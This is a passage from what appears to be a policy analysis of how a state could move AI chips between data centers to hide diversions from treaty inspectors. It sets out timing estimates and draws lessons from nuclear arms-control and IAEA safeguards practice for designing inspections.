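A state could probably match this rate, and perhaps exceed it, by choosing its crews, hiring enough trucks and practicing. But most of these machines were ordinary computers, probably without liquid cooling, and they didn't have to be in exact positions by a deadline. Isaacson also counted racks as they left Sacramento, so his count doesn't show how soon they were ready in Portland.

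The aftermath shows how different the two thresholds can be. Twitter was unstable for about two months. Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 Musk called the shutdown "quite catastrophic" because many functions depended on that one site. A month earlier he had said that Twitter's code contained 70,000 references to Sacramento. The instability came more from the software's dependence on the site than from damaged machines, and an inspector counting racks in Portland would not have noticed it.

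The manager's estimate of six to nine months also allowed for keeping Twitter running during the move and for upgrading Portland's rooms, which had different rack and power densities. A cheating state that borrows identical machines for a few days can skip the upgrades, and it may tolerate an interruption in service.

### Memphis, 2024

The fastest reported large installation is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. According to NVIDIA (2024), the project took 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports that each rack held 64 GPUs, so there were about 1,560 racks.

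Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that xAI set up its whole system of 100,000 GPUs in 19 days. If so, xAI installed an average of 5,300 GPUs a day, and 10,000 would have taken just under two days. That rate may be too high, because Nvidia's own announcement gives only the time until training started, and training could have started on part of the hardware.

Colossus is evidence of how long it takes to get hardware running, and Sacramento of how long it takes to load it. The builders of Colossus had to install a new network for 100,000 chips, whereas a covering move puts hardware back into an existing network. On the other hand, they worked with new machines that had not just spent hours on a truck, and they could spread their work over many parts of a huge building. Neither case shows how fast a practiced crew could move racks it had already moved many times.

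### An estimate for 10,000 chips and for 1,000

Suppose inspectors are about to visit a site that is 10,000 chips short, and the nearest site that can lend them is 300 km away by road. The state has to move 1,250 eight-accelerator servers or 139 NVL72 racks. At 40 servers or 12 racks per truck, it needs 32 trucks for the servers or 12 for the racks. Each truckload weighs about 5 tonnes for servers, assuming 130 kg each, or 16 tonnes for racks, both well within what a large truck can carry.

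If the lending and receiving sites have crews of the same size and trucks leave as soon as they are full, the receiving crew can start unloading while the lending crew is still loading. The relocation time is then the total time needed to assemble the crews and stop the computers' work, remove and load all the hardware, drive the last truck to the receiving site, and unload it. Most of the inputs to this calculation are assumptions.

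| Input | Fast | Middling | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling crews and stopping work | 1 h | 4 h | 24 h | Assumed |
| Two-person teams for servers, at each site | 100 | 50 | 20 | Assumed |
| Team's time per server, at each end | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min | Assumed |
| Four-person crews for racks, at each site | 40 | 20 | 12 | Assumed |
| Crew's time per rack, at each end | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | Assumed, with draining time from Lenovo's manual |
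| Driving 300 km | 4 h | 5 h | 6 h | Assumed |
| Two people connecting one rack's network | 2.8 h | 2.8 h | 7.5 h | Reported by Introl |
| Filling coolant, starting and testing | 2 h | 8 h | 72 h | Assumed, apart from 9 minutes of waiting in Nvidia's sequence |

In the fast case for servers, 100 teams remove 300 servers an hour and finish in 4.2 hours. Assembling takes one hour, driving takes four, and unloading the last truck takes 20 minutes, for a total of 9.5 hours. The time to get the servers running also includes connecting them, which is assumed to take as long per server as removing them, and testing them. For racks, each crew splits into two pairs to connect the cables.

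The results are in hours from the order to move:

| Hardware moved | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, in place | 9.5 | 26 | 95 |
| The same servers, running | 16 | 51 | 229 |
| 10,000 chips in 139 racks, in place | 9.5 | 25 | 80 |
| The same racks, running | 16 | 43 | 196 |
| 1,000 chips in 125 servers, in place | 6 | 11 | 38 |
| The same servers, running | 8 | 21 | 117 |
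| 1,000 chips in 14 racks, in place | 7 | 13 | 39 |
| The same racks, running | 10 | 22 | 115 |

In the middling case for racks, 20 crews would load ten racks an hour, or 240 a day, which is close to what happened in Sacramento. The fast case needs four times that rate, though only for three and a half hours. A state that has rehearsed could plausibly manage this, but no reported move confirms it. The fast case also needs enough loading docks. With servers, a full truck would leave every eight minutes, which is too often for a site with one or two docks.

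The estimates for getting racks running are less certain. In the middle case, the receiving site has 10,000 chips running about 32 hours after the first truck arrives, somewhat faster than the average at Colossus. In the fast case, this takes 11 hours, about four times as fast as Colossus. Having cables already in place would help, but a single faulty switch could use up the two hours allowed for testing. Inspectors planning for the worst case should still take the 16-hour figure seriously.

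Small gaps are much easier to fill. With the same crews, moving 125 servers takes six hours in the fast case, including 25 minutes of loading and four hours of driving. If the two sites were 30 km apart, the servers could be in place in a little over two hours. If the state used only a tenth of the people, moving 1,000 chips would take about as long as moving 10,000 with full crews. Almost any notice period would leave enough time to lend a small number of chips to a neighboring site.

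Longer distances give the inspectors more time. At a moderate 60 km an hour, every extra 300 km adds five hours. Aircraft could shorten a move across a large country. The 139 racks weigh 189 tonnes, which is about two loads for a large cargo plane. But getting them through two airports would probably take longer than driving 300 km.

Scher and colleagues would allow inspectors 12 hours to travel from the airport to the site, which is too long to prevent the fast case. If a state learned the destination when the plane landed and the inspectors took the full 12 hours, it could fill a 10,000-chip gap before they arrived. If the inspectors counted only running machines, the state would be about four hours too late.

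### What the move costs, and what traces it leaves

The borrowed chips do no useful work while they are away. In the middle case for servers, they spend 26 hours on the outward move, perhaps 24 hours at the inspected site, and another 51 hours getting home and running again. For 10,000 chips, that is at most a million chip-hours, worth about $2 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A state that did this four times a year would lose less than 5% of those chips' annual computing time, while the hidden project could run another 10,000 chips all year. Lost computing time alone would therefore be a weak deterrent.

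Lending the machines may disrupt the lending site more than this figure suggests. If the borrowed machines were part of a larger training run, staff would have to pause the run or restart it on fewer chips. Customers with data on those servers would notice the disruption, as Twitter's users did.

Breakage is harder to estimate. Lenovo tells technicians not to use a tray if any of its connectors are damaged or dirty, and each trip creates two more opportunities for that to happen. If 1% of 1,250 servers failed on each trip, 12 or 13 would need repairs. This would hardly affect a count, but a test of running machines would reveal the failures, and repeated moves would add to them.

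A large move is hard to keep secret. The fast case needs 400 workers for servers or 320 for racks, plus drivers, and the longer cases need relief shifts. In Sacramento, staff from other companies saw the racks being moved, and the owners' executives knew within hours. A state can choose loyal workers and order them to keep quiet, but dozens of trucks at two data centers on the same day may still appear in road camera footage, gate records or satellite images.

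Moving racks also changes how much electricity each site uses. Switching off 139 racks cuts demand at the lending site by 17 to 19 MW, and switching off even 14 cuts it by nearly 2 MW. The site could hide the drop by running electric heaters, or explain it as maintenance. The discrepancy at the inspected site lasts longer, because since the theft that site will have used less power than its declared chips need. Borrowed racks don't correct this if they are never switched on, and running them for a few days would still leave months of low readings in the records.

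## What arms-control treaties did about notice, movement and identification

Missile inspectors had to count weapons that could be moved. The Soviet SS-20, a nuclear missile with a range of 5,000 km, traveled on its own launch truck, so missiles could leave or enter a base before foreign inspectors arrived. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed on rules that set, often to the hour, what each side could do between the first notice of an inspection and the count.

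The first of these rules came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished U.S. and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) gives the text. START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers. Its inspection rules are in the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). New START took effect in 2011, and its more detailed procedures are in the *Annex on Inspection Activities* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) archive.

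### From first notice to count

A short-notice inspection under the INF Treaty went as follows:

1. At least 16 hours before landing, the inspecting side announced its airport of arrival, its arrival time, the inspectors' names and the hour at which it would name the site.
2. The team landed at one of a few agreed airports, called points of entry, where escorts examined its equipment.
3. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site and gave its coordinates.
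4. Within one hour of the time set for naming the site, the host had to stop anyone from removing missiles, launchers or support equipment from it.
5. Within nine hours of that time, the host had to deliver the team to the site.
6. After a briefing of at most an hour, the inspectors had 24 hours to look around, or 32 if the escorts agreed.

START I kept almost the same timetable, while New START gave the host more time. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a much slower procedure for "challenge inspections", in which one member state can demand an inspection of any site in another.

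| Step | INF Treaty | START I | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before landing | 16 h | 16 h | 32 h | 12 h |
| Naming of the site | 4–24 h after landing | 4–24 h after landing | Within 4 h of landing | 12 h before landing |
| Control of exits | No removals from 1 h after naming | No removals from 1 h after naming | No removals from 1 h after naming | Host records departing vehicles from 12 h after landing |
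| Arrival at the site | Within 9 h of naming | Within 9 h, or 24 h for bases with truck-launched missiles | Within 24 h of naming | Within 36 h of landing |
| Longest time from naming to start of inspection | 10 h | 10 h, or 25 h | 25 h | 120 h |

The last row shows the effective notice a host would have if nothing stopped it from moving hardware in the meantime. By the estimates in the previous section, filling a gap of 10,000 chips from 300 km away takes between 9.5 and 95 hours. Under the INF timetable, only a very well-prepared state would have enough time, and only just. New START's 25 hours would be about enough for a moderately prepared state, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's five days would be enough for a slow one.

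Five days is more tolerable at a chemical plant, where residues can persist after the chemicals are gone, than at a data center, where a removed server leaves no such residue in its rack. The procedure is also untested, since no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### Why the inspectors name the site only after landing

The INF notice gave the host at least 16 hours' warning before the inspectors' plane landed but did not name the site, so the host did not know which site to prepare. Such a warning is nearly useless to a state with gaps at two of its 20 data centers, because filling both would open gaps somewhere else.

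Under the treaties, inspectors named the site in advance when surprise had no value, as when they came to watch missiles being destroyed and named it 72 hours before landing.

However, the host could tell from the airport named in the notice which part of the country the inspectors would visit, at least 20 hours before they had to name the site. INF inspectors had to land at the point of entry closest to the site they meant to visit. START I tied each site to a particular point of entry, and the United States and Russia each had only two or three points of entry.

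That would be a serious flaw in an agreement on chips. Suppose the 20 data centers are split evenly between two points of entry, and both gaps are in the east. When the inspectorate names the eastern airport in its notice, the state starts sending chips from the west. At the 75 km an hour assumed in the fastest estimate, a well-prepared state could bring 10,000 chips from about 1,000 km away in 20 hours, and they would be in place before anyone named a site. The inspectorate could avoid this by using one airport for every site. Alternatively, a movement freeze at all declared sites could start with the first notice and, on the INF timetable, last about two days. The freeze would disrupt operators little, since the chips could keep running and the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would already require 14 days' notice of any transfer.

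### How a freeze replaces speed

Once a freeze on movement takes effect, the inspectors' travel time no longer affects the count. Under the INF Treaty, the host could legally remove items for only one hour after inspectors named the site, so the count would be the same whether the team arrived in two hours or nine. New START could allow a full day for the journey for the same reason. In the fastest estimate for moving servers, one hour is only long enough to assemble the crews and shut down the machines.

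But the INF and START I freezes ban only removals and do not stop the host from bringing missiles into the site after the inspectors have named it. The drafters were worried about a state with too many missiles, which would want to remove the extra ones before the count. A state that has diverted chips has too few at the site and wants to bring some in. An agreement on chips that copied the INF clause word for word would leave it legal to bring in chips to hide the shortfall.

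The simplest fix is to ban arrivals at the named site as well. A ban on departures from every other declared site would also stop the state from borrowing chips, but not from bringing back diverted chips from a hidden building.

START I required the host to return truck-mounted missile launchers to their base within 24 hours after inspectors named it, because the launchers spent part of their time away. To guard against abuse of this rule, inspectors could read a unique identifier on each of these missiles, and they waited until they were at the base to choose which of its fenced parking areas, called restricted areas, to inspect. The other areas stayed frozen for another six hours, which made it hard to shift a launcher from one to another. Inspectors at a large data-center campus could likewise name the campus first and choose the building after they arrive.

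New START suggests a better rule for chips. Its inspectors could read the identifiers of spare missiles that were at the site when the freeze took effect, so the count referred to a fixed moment. If data center inspectors counted only the chips present when a freeze took effect, chips that arrived later would not help the state, provided the inspectors could tell the two groups apart.

Hosts also need a way to explain legitimate absences. START I escorts had to give the type of each missing item and the reason for its absence. If fewer than 70% of the aircraft at a bomber base would be present, the host had to tell the inspectors before they set out, and they could then pick another site. A data center will always have some servers away for repair. A similar rule could cover them, as long as the operator reported the repairs before the draw.

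### Who watches the exits before the inspectors arrive

The weakness of a freeze is that the host enforces it, with no inspector at the gate for up to eight hours under the INF Treaty and up to 23 under New START. In eight hours, a well-prepared state could fill a 10,000-chip gap with chips from a site about 190 km away, again assuming a speed of 75 km an hour.

After arriving, INF inspectors could patrol the perimeter, stand at the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. START I inspectors had similar rights, but vehicles were free to leave unless the team leader assigned people to the exits before the opening briefing ended.

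Both sides could accept the unwatched hours partly because missiles are hard to hide on a road and each side had satellites to look for them. Servers can be loaded indoors and moved in ordinary trucks. Satellite images might show unusual traffic at a data center, but not what was in the trucks.

To cover these hours, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site no later than 12 hours after the team lands. The host can use traffic logs, photographs or video, and must give the records to the inspectors when they reach the site. The inspectors then set up their own watch at the exits, where they can search departing vehicles other than private cars. They have no right to search vehicles entering the site, so this rule too would have to change for chips.

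A host willing to cheat on the freeze could also doctor the log. Sealed cameras owned by the inspectorate would be more convincing. When inspectors reached the site, they could play back the hours since the freeze and see which machines had arrived too late to count. The cameras would therefore not need to transmit anything, which should make them easier for operators to accept.

Even if borrowed servers got in unseen, inspectors at the exits could keep them from leaving for a day or more. The lending site would be missing those servers all that time, and a second team inspecting it might notice. START I let each side run up to ten inspections at once while checking the other's initial declaration, but only one at a time in the routine visits that followed, which would have ruled out a second team. An agreement on chips would do better to keep the right to simultaneous inspections permanently.

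### Permanent watch at the gate

Inspectors were stationed permanently at a few factories. The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which was legal and slightly larger. American inspectors had to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving the plant inside an SS-25 (Moscow Times, 2012).

The treaty gave the United States the right to watch the plant's gates for up to 13 years. Every vehicle large enough to carry a missile had to leave through one portal, which could have at most one road and one railway line. The plant could have two other exits, which sensors monitored. Up to 30 inspectors weighed and measured vehicles, and they could scan the missile canisters and open eight of them a year. No aircraft could land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

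Scher and Thiergart propose a comparable sequence for AI chips. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, then use security cameras to check that they stay there. The first count matters because a camera only records what happens after it is installed. If inspectors count the sites one after another and install cameras as they go, a state can have the same chips counted at several sites. START I's ten simultaneous inspections are a useful precedent for the first count.

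Inspectors could not watch every large data center in person. Even the low estimate of 335 sites would require about 10,000 inspectors at 30 per site, while START I capped each side's list of gate monitors at 300. Cameras and door sensors would have to do most of the monitoring, with inspectors visiting to check the equipment.

Data centers are also harder to watch than missile plants because even a small vehicle can carry enough chips to matter. INF inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small or too light to hold a missile, but a car could carry several GB300 trays, each with four accelerators.

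Checking only vans and trucks at the gate would still prevent a state from moving large numbers of chips to hide a shortfall. If each car carried two eight-chip servers, moving 10,000 chips would take 625 trips, far too many for the hours before an inspection. The state could still remove chips slowly, since one unchecked car a day would take out 5,840 in a year. But it could not bring them back quickly by car, so a random visit would find them missing. Even this limited monitoring would therefore make occasional counts much more useful.

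### Tags and unique identifiers

Secret deployments are harder to detect under a treaty that limits the number of weapons than under a complete ban. Fetter and Garwin point out that a complete ban also ends the training, testing and repair that could serve as cover for such deployments. Under a numerical limit these activities continue, and an inspector who sees a missile on a truck cannot tell whether it is one of the permitted ones.

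Their solution is to issue one tag for each weapon the treaty allows, so any untagged weapon is a violation. Fetter and Garwin developed the idea further for the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which was then under negotiation and expected to cover more than 140,000 items in 21 countries. They thought monitoring so many items with human inspectors alone would be expensive, intrusive and extremely difficult.

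For chips, this argument applies when a state has secretly bought or made more than it declared. It applies much less when a state moves chips between data centers to have them counted twice, because those chips are permitted and have genuine tags. Detecting that requires a list that ties each chip to a specific site.

New START created something close to a list of this kind. Each side put a unique identifier on every long-range missile and heavy bomber and gave the other side the numbers. The annex published by NTI required the identifier to be on the missile's first stage, with a copy on its canister and, for deployed missiles, on or near the launcher. Nobody could change the identifier afterwards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile or bomber. Inspectors could read the identifiers from a spot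 their escort chose, both on spare missiles at the sites they visited and on the deployed missiles they had picked for a closer look.

The host made these identifiers with its own technology and chose their size, and nothing in the annex makes them hard to copy. That was probably acceptable because each side was tracking only hundreds of missiles, with help from satellites, and could not easily pass off one missile as another for long. Copied numbers are a much more serious threat among thousands of identical servers, so chips would need attestation as well.

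Some hosts may refuse to have anything attached to their most sensitive equipment. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revives an early 1990s proposal for the Buddy Tag, which stays near a nuclear warhead without touching it. In a short-notice inspection, the host has to produce one tag for each warhead at the site. A motion sensor in each tag shows whether the host has moved it since the inspection was announced, which keeps the host from rushing spare tags to the chosen site.

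The Buddy Tag thus helps catch a state that has too many warheads and moves tags between sites to cover them. It would not reveal that a state had brought in borrowed servers to match tags that had never moved. For chips, the motion sensor would have to be on the server or the rack. A sealed sensor that recorded any movement in the past few days would expose a covering move even if every serial number were correct, so it would also work against recall. Staff also move servers for repairs, but they rarely move a hundred of them the day before an inspection.

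### How the inspections went

According to Baker, the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START had no known major failures. He counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations across nuclear arms control, such as developing a banned type of missile, and finds that the strongest systems detected all of them.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about moving hardware than it sounds, because a successful shell game would not appear among the known failures. Inspectors also did not work alone, since these systems included satellites and other intelligence. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, so that accusation rested on intelligence alone.

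One of the sharper disputes came in March 1990, when Soviet officials sent missiles out through the gate at Votkinsk over the objections of the American inspectors, who wanted to scan them first with newly installed X-ray equipment. The two sides settled the matter within weeks. The inspectors had not seen inside the canisters, but they knew at once that the missiles had left unscanned. Inspectors who visited only occasionally would have missed this.

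The longer interruptions had political causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that START I expired on December 5, 2009. New START did not take effect until February 2011, so neither side had a right to inspect for 14 months. The two countries then carried out 328 inspections under New START, close to the combined maximum of 36 a year, before pausing them in 2020 because of COVID-19.

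Those visits never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. It complained that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that the treaty let Russia inspect American sites without obstruction, and notes that Russia also failed to provide the data due on March 1, 2023. The treaty's only permitted extension ran out on February 5, 2026, almost six years after either country had last inspected the other's bases under the treaty.

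A state that wanted time to rearrange its chips could likewise delay a visa or close its airspace for a few days, then move the chips by truck while inspections were paused. An agreement on chips would therefore need a rule for interruptions, for example that cameras must keep recording and the next round of visits must start with a simultaneous count. The state could still switch off the cameras, but it would have to do so openly.

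### Where missiles and chips differ

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A single data center with 10,000 chips has 14 times as many items. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe is the closest precedent in scale, but the 140,000 items expected under it equal the number of chips in only 14 such data centers. Missile inspectors could look at every missile on a base, but chip inspectors will usually have to rely on samples.

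Missiles and chips also differ in how they are useful. A missile does its job by being ready, so it loses little value by staying still for an inspection, whereas a chip earns money by running. A freeze on movement suits data centers because the chips can keep running. Opening servers to read the identifying numbers inside costs a company more than a day's freeze.

Missiles belonged to the governments that signed the treaties, but most AI chips belong to companies, which have trade secrets and customers' work to protect. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), which apply to conventional forces in Europe, say the host may cover sensitive equipment during an inspection. A data-center operator could likewise cover screens and network equipment while leaving the serial numbers visible.

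Many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty stood on allies' territory. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections there required the consent of countries that had not signed the treaty. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's chips, some of those chips would also be in third countries, because companies own chips abroad. Without those governments' consent, inspectors could not enter the data centers there, and a state could borrow chips from them without leaving a shortage at any declared site.

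## How nuclear inspectors deal with material borrowed from another plant

A state can move uranium or plutonium between plants to hide from IAEA inspectors that some is missing. The IAEA calls this borrowing and has planned for it since at least the 1980s. Its glossary of safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, lists borrowing among the ways to conceal a diversion (IAEA, 2022). The state takes material from other facilities "to replace the diverted nuclear material for the duration of an IAEA inspection".

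Suppose reactors A and B use the same type of fuel assembly, a bundle of metal rods filled with uranium. Each reactor's books list 60 fresh assemblies.

1. The state sends ten assemblies from A to a secret plant.
2. The IAEA announces that it will inspect A in a week.
3. Staff at B truck ten of their assemblies to A and enter nothing in the books.
4. The inspectors count 60 assemblies at A. They hold radiation detectors to a few and find real uranium.
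5. The ten assemblies go back to B, where inspectors count them again the next month.

Radiation detectors would expose dummy fuel assemblies, but assemblies borrowed from another plant are genuine and pass the same test. The only sign of the loan is a shortage at the plant that lent them. In a booklet on its methods, the IAEA (1985) therefore prescribed radiation measurements to detect dummy fuel and simultaneous inspections to detect borrowed fuel.

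### Counting at several plants at once

The IAEA's simultaneous inspections can take place at the same moment or "within a short period of time". For chips, that period would have to be shorter than the time needed to move them, which could be about ten hours for 10,000 chips.

Inspectors need to coordinate visits only among plants that could lend each other usable material, such as reactors with the same type of fuel assembly. Chips can be grouped the same way, because a site that is missing GB300 racks cannot pass off H100 servers as replacements. If only five of the 20 sites in the earlier example held GB300 racks, five teams could count the racks at all five sites at once, and the state would have no other declared site to borrow from.

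Borrowing can also happen within one plant. At power stations with several reactors, the IAEA called for either a simultaneous count at all of them or particularly careful surveillance of any reactors not being counted. A data-center campus with several halls would need the same precautions.

The longest trial was in Canada. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, describe how the IAEA treated the country's unused uranium fuel as a single stock, from the conversion plant to the reactors. The trial covered four plants that handled loose uranium and many reactors. For four years, inspectors checked the inventories at nearly the same time, partly because the IAEA considered borrowing a very credible threat. This took eight extra inspection days a year, whereas checking shipments between the plants would have taken 250 to 1,000. When inspection dates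 could not be aligned, inspectors used temporary measures, including unannounced visits, to cover the interval.

In South Korea in 1989, the IAEA tried the same method at a fuel factory and the eight reactors it supplied, and the inspection effort at the factory fell by about half. The timing was fairly easy to arrange because only two of the reactors had fresh fuel in store. Sanborn and Lu also cite a calculation for a larger system of one conversion plant, three fuel factories and 21 reactors, in which the method cut inspection effort by about 30%.

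A chip inspectorate should not expect similar savings. The IAEA saved effort because it no longer had to check a steady flow of uranium between plants. Data centers send each other few chips, so simultaneous counts would mostly add work. Petit, a safeguards writer, rejected the method in 1987 because he thought it impractical to inspect many plants at once. The Canadian trial suggests that he was too pessimistic about a system of that size, but his objection is stronger for chips because there are hundreds of large data centers.

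Inspectors also have to account for material in transit at the time of the count. Otherwise an operator could claim that missing material was in transit, and two operators could cite the same shipment.

### Seals and cameras

A full count can take days, which gives staff time to carry items from a room that inspectors have checked to one they have not. Inspectors prevent this by sealing each batch once they have measured it. Opening a container with an IAEA seal leaves visible damage, although the seal does not lock it. Temporary cameras monitor the material when the count stops for the night.

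The IAEA also used seals at critical assemblies, which are experimental setups for reactor research. Their fuel can consist of many thousands of small plates or rods, which staff rearrange constantly. Staff could borrow fuel from the storeroom to fill a gap in the reactor core, so inspectors sealed storage rooms and containers to stop anyone from presenting the same pieces twice.

Seals also save work, because inspectors can check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. If the seal is broken, they have to remeasure. Fuel factories can use few long-term seals because their uranium keeps moving through the machines. Long-term seals would suit data centers better, since chips can run for months behind a sealed rack door. But each repair would break a seal, so the operator would need a way to report repairs, and an inspector or camera would need to confirm them.

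### Matching the sender's report with the receiver's

When nuclear material moves between plants, the state reports a decrease at one and an increase at the other. Each report identifies the batch and, where appropriate, the sending and receiving areas. Inspectors can then check that every shipment has a matching receipt.

Matching shipping and receiving records prevents A from claiming that it shipped its ten missing assemblies to a third plant, because that plant would have no record of receiving them. If the state falsified the third plant's books to agree, that plant would be ten assemblies short instead. Matching doesn't detect borrowing directly, because borrowing only works if it stays off the books. If A reported the ten assemblies from B, its books would list 70 assemblies but it would hold only 60, so it would still be ten short.

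A state has until 30 days after the end of the month to report a transfer, so inspectors might not learn of one made on March 1 until April 30. The IAEA normally gets at least two weeks' advance notice only for larger transfers abroad. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice for chip transfers, including those within a country, so inspectors would know before a visit which chips should be in transit.

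### How much notice the IAEA gives

Paragraph 83 of the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets how much notice inspectors must give before a routine inspection. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. The last column of the table compares these notice periods with the earlier estimates for moving 10,000 chips over 300 km.

| Type of visit | Notice | Would a state have time to fill the gap? |
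|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | At least 24 hours | Yes, if well prepared; a moderately prepared state would need an hour or two more |
| Any other routine inspection | At least one week | Yes, even if slow |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None | No, if counting starts promptly |
| Additional Protocol visit | At least 24 hours | Yes, if well prepared |
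| Additional Protocol visit to another part of a site that inspectors are already visiting | At least two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances | No |

The week's notice applies to low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to process much further before it could make a bomb. The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of such fuel within 12 months, compared with four weeks for fresh fuel containing plutonium. Chips need no processing, and at the rate calculated earlier, 800 stolen H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about two weeks. An annual simultaneous count would therefore come too late to prevent this.

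### Mailbox declarations

Even in an unannounced inspection, an operator could claim that ten missing assemblies were shipped out that morning and that the paperwork will follow. The inspectors could not disprove this on the spot, because the official report isn't due for weeks.

The IAEA's answer is the mailbox declaration. The operator regularly records what has arrived, what the plant has made and what has left, in a form that he cannot change later. The procedure has four steps:

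1. Each day, the operator enters the identity and contents of new items in a secure electronic mailbox.
2. He keeps each item on site for an agreed period, called the residence time.
3. Inspectors arrive on a random date, open the mailbox and work out which items should be present.
4. They choose some at random, attach temporary seals and measure them.

Together, these steps make up a short-notice random inspection. The short notice leaves the operator no time to bring in borrowed material, and the mailbox prevents the operator from changing the books instead. The IAEA says that such inspections can replace simultaneous ones at fuel factories. They would also work against a state that brings its diverted chips back for each visit, a tactic that checking serial numbers would not reveal.

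*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about all items from a random sample. Every item must have a chance of selection. The operator must declare each item's contents before knowing which items inspectors will check, and must be unable to alter an item between its selection and the check. The residence time helps meet the first condition, because an item that arrived and left between two possible inspection dates could never be in the sample.

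Inspectors can visit less often if the plant must hold each cylinder of uranium for longer. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated this trade-off for an enrichment plant, aiming for a 50% chance of detecting a significant diversion. With six inspections a year, the operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days. Ten inspections would reduce this to 20 days, 14 inspections to 14 days, and 18 inspections to 11 days. Halving the number of inspections therefore roughly doubles the holding time. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 inspections a year would be tolerable for both sides.

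### A minimum holding period for chips

Baker proposes a similar rule for AI chips, a minimum holding period. Most data centers could comply with little difficulty because they usually keep chips for years. Distributors and server factories would find it harder because they want to ship goods within days.

The rule would also hinder a state that tried to disguise a loan as an exchange. Suppose site A is missing 100 servers. The state could record that A had sent those 100 to site C and received 100 others in return. A's count would then be correct, but C would be 100 servers short. Without a holding period, the state could move the shortage again before each inspection. With a 30-day holding period, the servers sent to A would have to stay there, and any inspector who visited C during that time could find the shortage.

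A daily mailbox of operator declarations would be easier to keep for chips than for uranium, because most entries would record repairs and inventory software could file them automatically. The mailbox would have to list each server's serial number and rack position. A total alone would still match the inspectors' count if the operator had borrowed servers to replace missing ones.

### What happened in the trials

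The idea grew out of inspections at enrichment plants. In 1983 a group of countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the inspectorates that inspectors should be able to enter the centrifuge halls within two hours, including on random dates. A year later, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed adding the mailbox. According to *Short Notice Random Inspections*, the IAEA then looked into using such inspections at Canadian reactors and an American fuel factory.

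That factory belonged to General Electric. In 1989 and 1990, inspectors went there at two hours' notice to check uranium entering and leaving. They could measure individual fuel rods but not finished assemblies, and there was no mailbox. The IAEA concluded that it had not met its goal of covering all the material that passed through.

The next test, at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina, included a mailbox, which was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminum case. Staff submitted their data on floppy disks and also faxed it to Vienna. In six months they recorded about 2,700 events involving some 1,000 assemblies, and filed about 80% of the entries for assemblies within a day. Inspectors made eight unannounced visits between March and August 1993.

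The residence time was the weak point. Each assembly was supposed to stay for seven days, later cut to four, but because of production needs, about 40% were packed for shipping within seven days and 20% within four. Lists also disagreed with what inspectors found, because of data errors, software limits, items the inspectors could not reach and work going on around them.

On an average visit, the factory held about 160 assemblies, about 24 of them still within the planned residence time. The inspectors checked about three with a gamma-ray detector and about two with a more precise neutron measurement. Fishbone and colleagues argue that even with such small samples, random visits do better than the same number of scheduled ones, because they give inspectors a chance to check material that arrives and leaves between scheduled dates.

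The inspectors took an average of three hours after arriving to identify the assemblies they would check. That could be too long for chips, because in the fastest estimate a state could move 1,000 of them between sites 30 km apart in a little over two hours. An inspector who arrived without warning would therefore have to start watching the entrances immediately or go straight to the racks.

Inspectors got access faster in a Swedish trial at the ABB Atom fuel factory in 1995 and 1996, reaching the production area within 30 minutes. The factory declared its plans a week ahead, and inspectors could check almost all its material. The official report called the method cost-effective, and the operator liked it. But the inspectors lacked the resources for an adequate chance of detecting missing material. They also grouped uranium by customer order, so the factory could have substituted material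 from one order for another.

The most elaborate mailbox was at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in southern Ohio, where the United States was diluting highly enriched uranium from its military stockpile. Aronson and Gordon (2000) describe it in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*. Staff connected cylinders of uranium to nine feed stations around the clock, so they had to file each change as soon as possible instead of once a day. The IAEA sealed the computer's keyboard port so that the operator could add data only through a disk drive. When inspectors arrived, they plugged in the keyboard, copied the file and calculated which cylinder should be at which station.

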